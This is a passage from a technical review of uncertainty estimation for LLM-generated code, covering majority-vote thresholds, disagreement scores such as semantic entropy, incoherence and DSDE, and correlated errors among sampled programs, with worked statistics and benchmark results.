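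Other statistical guarantees for voting have the same limit. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) bounds the chance that a vote over n samples fails to find the model's most common answer. If there are k possible answers and the most common one leads every rival by at least δ, this chance is at most (k − 1) · exp(−nδ²/2). With ten possible answers and a lead of 0.2, 95% confidence takes 260 samples. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) also certifies a model's most common answer, and it describes its guarantee as "distinct from answer correctness".

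### From a high share to a correct program

To conclude that a program is correct because its group is large, one needs several further premises.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The samples are independent draws from one distribution | True by design for separate requests to one model with the same settings |
| The test inputs expose any difference in behaviour | Assumption |
| The task has one right output for each input, so correct programs coincide | Depends on the task |
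| The model writes a correct program often enough to reach the threshold | Assumption about the model and the task |
| Wrong programs scatter, so no wrong behaviour comes near the threshold | Assumption |

Independence is the safest of these assumptions. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that all existing certificates for voting depend on it. Bay and Yearick checked it by comparing five separate sampling sessions on the same mathematics problems. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007.

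When samples from several models are pooled, the share depends on the mix of models. For LiveCodeBench, Ravuri and Amarasinghe combined 50 programs from GPT-4o with 50 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. If one model produces a behaviour 90% of the time and the other 30%, the pooled true share in this equal mix is 0.60. The Chernoff bound still holds for a fixed mix, with C as the average.

Outside benchmarks, it is less certain that a task has only one right output. Dai and colleagues suspect that most practical requests allow several. Their example is a script that extracts all customers from a file, which could print or save them, and sort them or leave them in their original order. Correct programs would then fall into different groups.

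CodeT also relies on the assumption that wrong programs tend to differ from one another. Ravuri and Amarasinghe describe wrong programs as "essentially random". This is plausible for slips, but much less so when a task is easy to misread in a particular way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that wrong answers coincide more often when a model reasons before answering.

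A formula from Dai and colleagues shows how much depends on scatter. Suppose that two randomly chosen samples behave alike. If the correct behaviour has probability p and the wrong behaviours have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that the two samples are correct is

p² / (p² + q₁² + q₂² + …).

If half of a model's samples are correct and the rest are spread evenly over 50 wrong behaviours, two samples that behave the same are correct 98% of the time. If the wrong samples all behave alike, two matching samples are correct only 50% of the time, even though the model's pass@1 is unchanged. On one contest problem, Dai and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o produced a correct program with probability 0.07 and its most common wrong behaviour with probability 0.23. Two matching samples would then be correct at most about 8% of the time.

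The rule abstains too often when correct programs behave differently from each other, which lowers coverage, but it returns wrong programs when enough of those behave the same way. So the scatter of wrong programs matters most to someone who mainly wants to avoid errors. The rule will almost never return a wrong program, however rarely the model succeeds, as long as every wrong behaviour has a true share well below the threshold and the inputs distinguish the behaviours.

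When wrong answers are scattered, a correct answer can also win with a small share of the votes, and a high threshold then discards it. In the data that Bay and Yearick analysed, the correct answer was the most common one on 45% of problems but had more than half of the votes on only 20%. A threshold of 0.5 would have discarded more than half of the correct winners.

More samples also cannot separate a wrong program from a correct one if the test inputs miss the difference between them. A failure in either the samples or the inputs is enough to cause a wrong return, so the two risks add up, although Ravuri and Amarasinghe write that the guarantees from n samples and m inputs "compound multiplicatively".

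### Why the largest group's share runs high

The rule uses the vote share of the largest group, which tends to overstate that group's true share because a group may be the largest partly through luck. Ravuri and Amarasinghe call the vote share an unbiased estimate of the true share, but this would be right only if someone picked a program first and then drew fresh samples to see how many agreed with it.

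Suppose a model has only two behaviours for a task, each with a true share of 0.50. In ten samples, the larger group has an average share of 0.62. Its share reaches a threshold of 0.60 in 75% of cases, although neither behaviour has a true share that high. With 100 samples, the average falls to 0.54 and the chance of reaching 0.60 drops to about 6%. If no two samples agreed, the largest group would still have a share of 1/n, or 0.10 for ten samples.

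This is a form of the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomized experiments, shows that when two true averages are equal, the larger estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The coin-like example fits this well, since ten times as many samples cut the bias by a factor of about three, from 0.12 to 0.04. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the overestimate also grows with the number of contenders.

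The remedy is to choose the group with one batch of samples and measure its share with another. Similarly, Ota and colleagues' test is valid only for an answer fixed before sampling. Another option is to keep a single batch and add up the risk over all groups. If two groups each have a true share of 0.40, the chance that either reaches 0.60 is 33% with ten samples and less than 0.01% with 100. The bias is therefore mainly a problem for small samples. Setting the threshold on labelled tasks with the same n also makes the bias matter less, because those vote shares will be inflated too.

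### Ten samples and a hundred

With ten samples, the vote share moves in steps of 0.1. Thresholds of 0.61 and 0.70 are then the same rule, since both require seven matching programs, while 0.60 requires six. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 cuts the chance of accepting a group with a true share of 0.40 from 17% to 5%, and the chance of accepting one with a true share of 0.80 from 97% to 88%. With 100 samples, the same change raises the requirement from 60 programs to 61 and makes little difference. A threshold tested with 100 samples may therefore behave quite differently with ten.

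Small samples also miss rare behaviours. Dai and colleagues measured semantic entropy, the disagreement score introduced earlier, for GPT-4o on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. The score rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30 and then grew much more slowly, so they chose 30.

Checking the share repeatedly and stopping as soon as it reaches the threshold makes a false pass more likely. If the system checks a group with a true share of 0.40 after five samples and again after ten, the chance that it reaches 0.60 at either check is 35%, about twice the 17% for a single check after ten. The binomial formula and the bound assume that n is fixed in advance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a stopping rule that remains valid under repeated checking. After each new sample, it tests whether the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up and ahead of all the remaining answers combined, and it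 stops once the evidence for both is strong enough. The rule certifies which answer the model gives most often, but not that the answer's vote share exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Temperature

A behaviour's true share depends on the model and its sampling settings, such as temperature. If a program's behaviour depends on whether a single token is ">" or ">=", and the model gives these probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1, the leading behaviour has a true share of 0.60. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them to add up to 1, which raises that share to 0.69. The share is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.57 at 1.5. The same behaviour could therefore pass or fail a threshold of 0.60 depending on the temperature, even though the model itself has not changed.

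Real programs involve many such choices, but the general effect is similar. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), which covers temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, programs generated at higher temperatures behaved more differently from one another and were less likely to fail together, but fewer of them were valid. The threshold rule needs more scatter among wrong programs, but a high temperature can also split up or break the correct ones. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that temperature affects both a vote's eventual accuracy and the number of samples needed to reach it.

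As explained earlier, a unanimous vote at a temperature of zero is no evidence of correctness, even though the text of the samples may still vary. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found between 6 and 11 versions of the code per experiment from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the differences were cosmetic, such as variable names and comments, so all the versions would fall in one behaviour group.

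### What the samples cost

For n programs and m inputs, the rule takes n + m model requests and n × m program runs. With 100 of each, that is 200 requests and 10,000 runs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe say the requests take most of the time because each run is quick. This may not hold for slow programs, since a program that never finishes uses its whole time limit on every input.

The requests can be cheap. Li and Long paid $14.28 for 38,871 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, or about four cents per hundred. Those were for mathematics answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and a model that reasons at length before writing a program would cost more. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, stopping once one answer led by three votes or after nine samples at most. This matched the accuracy of 17 samples with 21% of the tokens.

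When the threshold is above 0.5, the system can stop sampling early without changing any decision, provided that it generates the test inputs first and groups the programs as they arrive. With n = 100 and t = 0.60, it can return a program as soon as one group reaches 60, which takes about 63 samples if the group's true share is 0.95. It can abstain as soon as no group can still reach 60, which happens after 42 samples if every program behaves differently.

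## Other ways to score disagreement among samples

The vote share depends only on the size of the largest group. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks. On the first task, six programs behave one way and four behave another. On the second, six behave alike and the other four all behave differently from one another. The vote share is 0.60 on both tasks, so a threshold rule treats them the same way. But a single rival behaviour has 40% of the samples on the first task, while no rival has more than 10% on the second. Several other scores take the sizes of the smaller groups into account, but they differ in which majority they treat as more trustworthy.

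### Semantic entropy and the margin

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for ordinary text, with groups of answers that mean the same thing. For programs, the score uses behaviour groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fraction of samples in group i. The 6–4 task has an entropy of −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, and the 6–1–1–1–1 task has 1.23. These are the lowest and highest values possible for ten samples with a vote share of 0.60. By this score, the scattered task is the more doubtful one.

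*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) computes the pᵢ from the model's token probabilities, adjusted for program length, instead of by counting samples. It also trains small classifiers to predict from the model's internal state whether the entropy will be high or low. One version does this before the model has written any code. Predicting the entropy would save the computation spent on sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

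The margin is the largest group's lead over the runner-up. It is 0.20 on the 6–4 task and 0.50 on the scattered one, so it ranks the two tasks the other way round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the margin in a rule for choosing which answers to mathematics and science questions a model should learn from. The rule accepts the most common answer only if its share is at least 0.375 and its lead is more than 0.125. Both example tasks would pass. An answer with 40% of the samples has a large enough share, but it would fail if another answer had 38%. The margin matters most when the threshold is low, because a group with share s always leads by at least 2s − 1, which is already 0.80 at a share of 0.90.

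There is a good argument for the margin. If each task has only one right behaviour, at least four of the ten programs are wrong on each. On the 6–4 task, at least four of the wrong programs behave alike, so the group of six could also share a mistake. On the other task, the four programs outside the majority seem to have unrelated mistakes. But many different failures may mean that the task is hard for the model, which would make its majority program less trustworthy too. Finding out which effect is stronger requires measurement.

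Entropy is also known to miss consistent mistakes, because a model that makes the same mistake every time has an entropy of zero. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) intended it to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

An entropy cut-off also depends on the number of samples. The maximum entropy for n samples is ln n, which is 2.30 for ten samples and 4.61 for 100, so a cut-off chosen for ten samples may be far too strict for 100.

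### Incoherence

Other scores compare the samples two at a time. HonestCoder, the system Li, Zhu and colleagues present in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024), does this without running any code. It draws 20 programs and averages the similarity of all pairs, using a weighted mix of text, syntax, data flow and embeddings. If the average is above a threshold, it shows the programs; otherwise it replies that it can't solve the task. With four open models, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74 on Python and Java tasks, where a task counted as solved if any of five programs passed. Simple text similarity alone scored at most three points lower.

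*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) compares behaviour instead, defining incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a randomly drawn input. If programs from different groups in the example give different outputs on every input, incoherence is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is 0.48 for the 6–4 task and 0.60 for the scattered one.

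Unlike the other scores, incoherence comes with a proof about error. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that they differ is therefore no greater than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong. Both programs come from the same model, so these two chances are equal. If I is the incoherence and E is the probability that a random sample is wrong on a random input, then

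I ≤ 2E, or E ≥ I/2.

The error is thus at least 0.24 on the 6–4 task and 0.30 on the scattered one. These bounds are correct but loose. At most one behaviour can be right, so the vote share alone implies that at least 40% of the samples are wrong on each task.

Valentin and colleagues write that error detection based on incoherence "never produces false positives". This holds in the sense that, if every input is valid and has only one right output, incoherence above zero proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. The majority program could still be correct, including on both example tasks. A filter that abstains whenever incoherence is above zero in effect requires unanimity, so it would discard a correct program that 95 of 100 samples agree with.

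The experiments covered 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task. The team made 1,000 inputs per task by fuzzing (randomly altering) the benchmark's own inputs. Among the tasks on which a model's samples sometimes erred, the check found some disagreement, meaning incoherence above zero, for 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues describe this as identifying about two-thirds of incorrect programs, although strictly it is two-thirds of the tasks with some error.

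With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling more programs per task increased the share of tasks with errors that were detected, from 40% with two programs to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81%, while going from 100 inputs to 10,000 only increased it from 68% to 74%. Incoherence also ranked the 16 models almost exactly as their pass rates did, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. It is therefore useful for comparing models on tasks that have no tests, though it is imprecise for judging a single program.

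Sampling can also put a statistical bound on incoherence. If 299 comparisons, each with two newly sampled programs and a new input, show no disagreement, incoherence is at most 1% with 95% confidence. That would take 598 programs per task. The experiments instead drew pairs repeatedly from the same ten programs, so the guarantee applies only to those ten and not to the model's future samples.

### Weighting disagreement by distance

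Launer and colleagues' vote gives credit for partial agreement when it picks a program. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David) argues that disagreement scores should also give credit for partial agreement, and that existing ones mostly do not. It classifies the scores by four design choices.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to tell whether programs agree | text, embeddings, a language model's judgement, symbolic execution or running the programs |
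| What to aggregate | group sizes alone, as in semantic entropy, or comparisons between pairs |
| Which pairs to compare | all pairs, or one chosen behaviour against the rest |
| How to score a difference | binary (same or different) or graded |

They found no existing score that compared pairs and graded the differences, so they proposed two. Both start from a distance d between groups, the average difference in their outcomes over all inputs. For one input, the difference is 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if they are unequal or only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

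Semantic Distance Entropy, or SDE, covers all pairs of groups:

SDE = the sum of pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ over all pairs i < j.

Dominant Semantic Distance Entropy, or DSDE, compares everything with the group c that contains the first sample, which is the program the user would see:

DSDE = the sum of pᵢ · d꜀ᵢ over all groups i other than c.

If the two groups in the 6–4 task differ on every input, SDE is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24. If they differ on one input in ten, it is 0.024. DSDE falls from 0.40 to 0.04 between these two cases if the first sample is in the group of six. When all groups differ on every input and the first sample is in the largest group, DSDE is one minus the vote share, so it adds no information to the vote.

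However, HonestCoder and incoherence already filled the gap in the classification, although He and colleagues list both as binary. HonestCoder's similarities are graded, and so is incoherence, since two programs that differ on one input in ten contribute a tenth as much as two that differ on every input. By the published formulas, incoherence is twice SDE if no program crashes. Doubling a score doesn't change how it ranks programs, so incoherence and SDE should have the same AUROC on the same samples and inputs.

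### How well the distance scores rank programs

The main experiment used all 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, with ten programs sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and ten fuzzed inputs for each problem. The AUROC measures how well each score predicts whether the first sample passes the hidden tests, which is not quite the same as predicting whether the majority program passes. In this comparison, semantic entropy is based on groups formed by a language model rather than by running the programs.

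| Model | pass@1 | SDE | DSDE | Incoherence | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy (model-judged groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.2% | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.534 | 0.646 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.5% | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.668 | 0.639 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.7% | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.606 | 0.739 | 0.687 |

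DSDE clearly ranks programs well here, but its large lead over the baselines is harder to interpret. Incoherence and SDE have nearly the same formula, so grading the differences can't explain why incoherence scores 0.534 and SDE scores 0.826. The cause may be the inputs, the handling of crashes (which occurred in 20% to 27% of program runs) or how the team implemented the baseline. HonestCoder's figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are also identical to three decimals at every difficulty level, which may be a data error, since the two models have such different pass rates.

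The semantic entropy baseline looks weak too. Bouchard and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge, reached 0.83 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench with other models. An appendix to He and colleagues' paper reports another score, labelled only "SE", which appears to be semantic entropy over the same execution groups as SDE. Its AUROC for GPT-4o mini is 0.824, compared with 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. If that reading is right, most of the improvement comes from running the programs, and the distances add about two points at best. The distances help more in predicting the fraction of tests a program passes, where the correlation is −0.54 for SE and −0.62 for DSDE.

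Performance varied a good deal between benchmarks. These are the DSDE results for GPT-4o mini:

| Benchmark | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 0.844 |
| HumanEval-X, C++ | 0.804 |
| HumanEval-X, Python | 0.757 |
| MBPP | 0.752 |
| HumanEval-X, Java | 0.745 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.668 |

HumanEval-X is a translation of HumanEval into several languages. For BigCodeBench, the team grouped programs differently, by which conditions of the specification they satisfied, because many of its tasks have side effects, randomness or several valid outputs. Even so, the AUROC was only 0.668, about halfway between guessing and the LiveCodeBench figure.

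The LiveCodeBench figure depends on the mix of problems. For GPT-4o mini, DSDE's AUROC was 0.796 on easy problems, 0.752 on medium ones and 0.829 on hard ones, all below the 0.844 for the whole set. The overall figure therefore partly reflects DSDE separating easy problems from hard ones. For Claude Opus 4.5 on easy problems, the AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, but the model failed so few of them that this figure is very uncertain.

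The fuzzer also started from the benchmark's own test inputs, which a user with a new task would not have. Without them, DSDE's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.752 to 0.711 on MBPP. However, DSDE needed little computation. With three programs and three inputs per problem, it still reached an AUROC of 0.783 in about two seconds.

He and colleagues illustrate the value of distance with two problems on which the samples split 8–2. On one, the groups differ on a tenth of the inputs and the first sample is correct. On the other, they differ on every input and the first sample is wrong. DSDE is 0.02 and 0.80 respectively, while the vote share is 0.80 on both. But the first sample on the second problem belongs to the group of two, and a majority vote would have returned a program from the group of eight, so that sample's failure is not evidence against the vote.

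The first problem is a better argument for using distance, because two of the ten programs crashed only on negative numbers. If an unusual or invalid input splits programs that otherwise agree, the vote share drops as much as it would for a serious disagreement, while SDE and DSDE hardly change.

In the appendix, He et al. also tested abstention with GPT-4o mini on LiveCodeBench. The rule accepts the first sample if its score is at or below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off on part of the labelled problems and tested it on the rest, rotating through five parts. The chosen cut-off was the one with the highest accuracy (the fraction of decisions to accept or abstain that were correct), subject to a limit on the false acceptance rate.

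| Score | Limit on false acceptance | Accuracy on held-out problems | False acceptance on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDE | 5% | 74.5% | 6.4% |
| DSDE | 5% | 74.5% | 6.4% |
| SDE | 20% | 73.4% | 6.9% |
| DSDE | 20% | 75.0% | 6.8% |

With the limit set at 5%, the average rate on new problems was slightly higher. Given the model's pass rate of 49%, these figures imply that the rule accepted about 55% of correct programs. Coverage would then be about 30%, with an accepted error of about 11%. Accuracy varied between the five parts with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, about three times what chance would produce with some 211 problems in each. The parts presumably differed in difficulty, so a cut-off performed unevenly even within one benchmark.

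### Code-MUE and the pattern of agreement

In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) object to any score that averages over pairs of samples, because quite different patterns of disagreement can have the same average. For example, if the groups differ on every input, ten samples split 6–4 have an incoherence of 0.48, and so do ten split 7–1–1–1.

Their score uses a table with one row and one column per program, where each entry is the fraction of inputs on which two programs behave the same. They divide the table by the number of programs, n, and compute its eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and describe how the table breaks up into blocks of agreement. Applying the entropy formula to the eigenvalues gives the von Neumann entropy, which they divide by ln n so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

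When no two groups agree on any input, the eigenvalues are the group shares, and Code-MUE equals semantic entropy divided by ln n. When groups partly agree, Code-MUE is lower. If the groups of six and four agree on nine inputs out of ten, the eigenvalues are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the score falls from 0.29 to 0.08. The table compares all the scores, assuming for DSDE that the first sample is in the group of six.

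| Score | 6–4, differing on every input | 6–1–1–1–1, differing on every input | 6–4, differing on one input in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| Incoherence | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| SDE | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| DSDE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Code-MUE | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

Code-MUE distinguishes 6–4 from 7–1–1–1, scoring them 0.29 and 0.41. Users may not want this ordering, because it rates the second task as more uncertain even though its majority is larger and no other answer has more than one vote.

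Ren and colleagues tested eight models with 100 programs and up to 20 inputs per task. Across the models, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on HumanEval, from 0.79 to 0.90 on 200 MBPP tasks and from 0.66 to 0.91 on 200 tasks of translating programs between languages. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs to repair, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. These figures are not comparable with those for SDE and DSDE, because a task counted as solved if at least one of the 100 samples passed. The comparison covered only scores based on text, embeddings, program length and token probabilities, and left out vote share and incoherence. The results therefore show again that running programs works better than reading them, but they do not show that eigenvalues work better than counting votes.

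Timeouts are a weak point for all scores that run programs. On one HumanEval task, a model kept writing a correct program that was too slow to finish on large inputs. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement, so it assigned the task high uncertainty even though the samples used the same logic. Ren and colleagues defend this as a safety feature, since code that can't finish in reasonable time is of little use.

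### Combining agreement with other evidence

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals, of which only the first measures agreement between samples. The model writes ten plans in ordinary language, and the first signal compares their wording step by step. The second is the average entropy at the five most uncertain tokens of a single program, because an average over all tokens could hide high uncertainty about a single operator. For the third, the model writes ten tests with expected outputs, and the score is the fraction that the program fails.

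Across five open models and four benchmarks, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. The tests contributed the most. With one Qwen3 model on MBPP, removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.748 to 0.617, while removing either of the other signals lowered it by less than 0.01. This suggests that even imperfect tests provide information that agreement between plans does not.

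The three signals have different scales, so the method replaces each value with its rank among all programs in the evaluation set, then adds the ranks. A program's score therefore depends on the other tasks in the set. The same program could rank in the safest tenth of a hard benchmark and in the middle of an easy one. According to the paper, such scores "have no meaningful absolute calibration", so a score of 0.3, for example, does not correspond to any particular chance of being correct.

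### Whether a better score fixes the cut-off

AUROC has a similar limitation, because it measures only the order of the scores within one benchmark. Suppose that correct programs have disagreement scores of 0 to 0.2 on one benchmark and wrong programs have scores of 0.3 to 0.5. On another benchmark, correct programs score 0 to 0.4 and wrong programs 0.6 to 0.9. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in both cases, but no single cut-off separates correct from wrong programs on both benchmarks. A cut-off of 0.5, for example, separates them perfectly on the second but accepts every wrong program on the first.

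A better ranking still helps, because it reduces the damage a poorly placed cut-off can do. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.668, as on BigCodeBench, a cut-off that accepts 80% of correct programs also accepts about 59% of wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.844, as on LiveCodeBench, it accepts about 28% of wrong programs. But someone still has to find the cut-off that accepts 80% of correct programs, and it may lie at a different score on each benchmark. Li, Zhu and colleagues leave that choice to the user, while He and colleagues choose the cut-off using labelled problems from the same benchmark.

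Zero incoherence is a natural cut-off that needs no labelled data, but the error that remains at that cut-off can differ between benchmarks. Valentin and colleagues tested the same models with the same settings on HumanEval and MBPP. Among tasks where the samples showed no disagreement, the average chance that a sample was wrong on a random input was 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP.

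## When the samples agree on a wrong program

Samples can all behave alike because they all make the same mistake. They come from the same model and answer the same prompt, so if the model's training favours an approach that doesn't fit the task, or the model tends to misread a phrase in the prompt, every sample is prone to the same error.

The earlier point that samples from separate requests are independent holds for a given task, because one sample's result doesn't change the chances for the next. But those chances vary from task to task, and the person running the filter doesn't know them. A wrong sample is evidence that the model often gets that task wrong, so it gives that person more reason to expect further wrong samples.

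### The jury argument

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each juror chooses between two verdicts, votes independently and has the same probability p of being right. As the jury grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) bound how often the majority is wrong. With 64 samples, the majority is wrong at most 0.6% of the time if each sample has a 70% chance of being right, and at least 99.4% of the time if each has a 30% chance. These bounds are the two-answer version of Li and Long's result for plurality voting.

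The theorem holds for one task at a time. It fails for a whole benchmark if p is the average pass rate, because a model isn't equally good at every task. For example, two imaginary models both have a pass@1 of 70%. Model A has a 70% chance of solving each task. Model B has a 90% chance on 60% of the tasks and a 40% chance on the rest. For both models, wrong samples for the same task all behave alike. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the majority is right.

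| Samples per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | practically 100% | 61% |

Model B does worse with 101 samples than with one, because a large majority vote almost always picks a wrong program on its harder tasks. After one wrong sample, the chance that the next is also wrong rises from 30% to 50% for model B but stays at 30% for model A.

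The premise that a sample is more likely to be right than wrong fails on some tasks. When wrong programs behave differently from one another, the correct behaviour only has to be more common than any single wrong one. But the votes can't show whether this condition holds. As Wang and colleagues point out, a wrong majority may look highly reliable, and in general only outside evidence can expose it.

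### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. The gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether they do, using 27 versions of one program.

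*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Students at two universities, working from the same specification without communicating, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

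If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict how often two or more fail on the same input. The actual number was far higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), describes the individual versions as extremely reliable despite their shared failures. A few kinds of fault, mostly in geometric calculations, caused most of these failures. The programmers made mistakes in the same places even though they were different people with partly different teaching, and samples from one model differ much less than they did.

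Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can use tools and revise their own code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. In one especially common mistake, programs checked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by computing the circle through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

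Taking a majority vote on each input still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 across all possible trios. However, one program that failed on 10,469 inputs accounts for more than half of that 387, and any vote can easily correct a lone bad program. The share with no failures changed less, rising from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. The published counts are consistent with about 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, any two of these programs would outvote the third member of their trio.

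The threshold rule in this report counts votes for whole programs instead of single outputs. If it were applied to all 48 programs and all one million inputs, the 27 faultless programs would form a group with a vote share of 0.56, and a threshold of 0.60 would reject them.

### Wrong majorities from one model

Wei and colleagues measured how often samples from a single model agree on a wrong program. They sampled six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and grouped them by their outputs on the hidden tests. They kept only the problems on which at least three of the six programs were wrong, and looked for groups of five or more wrong programs.

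| Source of the six programs | Problems with a wrong group of five or more |
|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% |
| Three from each model | 6% |

Five programs out of six is a vote share of 0.83, so a threshold of 0.80 would have returned a wrong program on nearly half of the Qwen3-8B problems in this set.

In one example, the task is to count how many numbers must be removed from the end of a list to collect every number from 1 to k. For the list [3, 1, 5, 4, 2] and k = 2, the answer is 4. Three programs from Qwen3-8B went through the list in different ways, but all counted only the removed numbers between 1 and k, which gives 2 here. The programs from GLM4-9B made a different mistake, counting positions from the front of the list.

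In the mixed set, a wrong group of five needs at least two programs from each model, so the drop to 6% suggests that these two models seldom share a mistake. But the figure is also lower because the count includes problems where one model gets all three of its programs wrong and the other gets all three right, and no wrong group can then be larger than three. The 6% is a reasonable guide to how often a mixed vote would go wrong at this threshold, but it probably makes the two models' mistakes look more different than they are.

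Mixing samples from two models can also push correct programs below the threshold. If only one model can solve a problem, correct programs get at most half of the votes.

### Entropy over two models

Wei and colleagues' remedy is to compute semantic entropy over samples from several models. For each behaviour group, they average its share of the samples across the models, and then apply the usual entropy formula to these averages. The result splits into two parts:

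pooled entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models.

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if every model spreads its samples over the groups in the same proportions, and with two models it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. A single model's entropy doesn't include it.

| Two models' samples | Within models | Between models | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
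| Both always make the same mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each always makes its own mistake | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| One is always right, the other always makes the same mistake | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Both split evenly between the same two behaviours | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Pooling does not reveal the problem in the first case. It does in the second, where each model alone would have looked perfectly certain. The third case shows a drawback of pooling, because a strict cut-off would now discard a program that one model gets right every time.

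To see whether the gain outweighs the drawback, Wei and colleagues compared 12 samples from one model with six from each of two models on LiveCodeBench. Their rule accepts a task if its entropy is at or below a cut-off, and returns the longest program in the largest group. The table shows the true acceptance rate at false acceptance rates of 5% and 10%.

| Main model | Added model | At 5%, alone → pooled | At 10%, alone → pooled |
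|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% → 72% | 62% → 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% → 49% | 36% → 77% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% → 60% | 81% → 87% |

Pooling helped in every case, mostly by a wide margin. However, the single-model figures for Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20B almost exactly double between false-acceptance rates of 5% and 10%. This would happen if the figures were interpolated linearly from zero to the strictest possible cut-off, an entropy of zero, at which all 12 samples agree. If so, each of these models was unanimous on at least 10% of the problems it got wrong, and no cut-off on its entropy could have kept false acceptance down to 5%.

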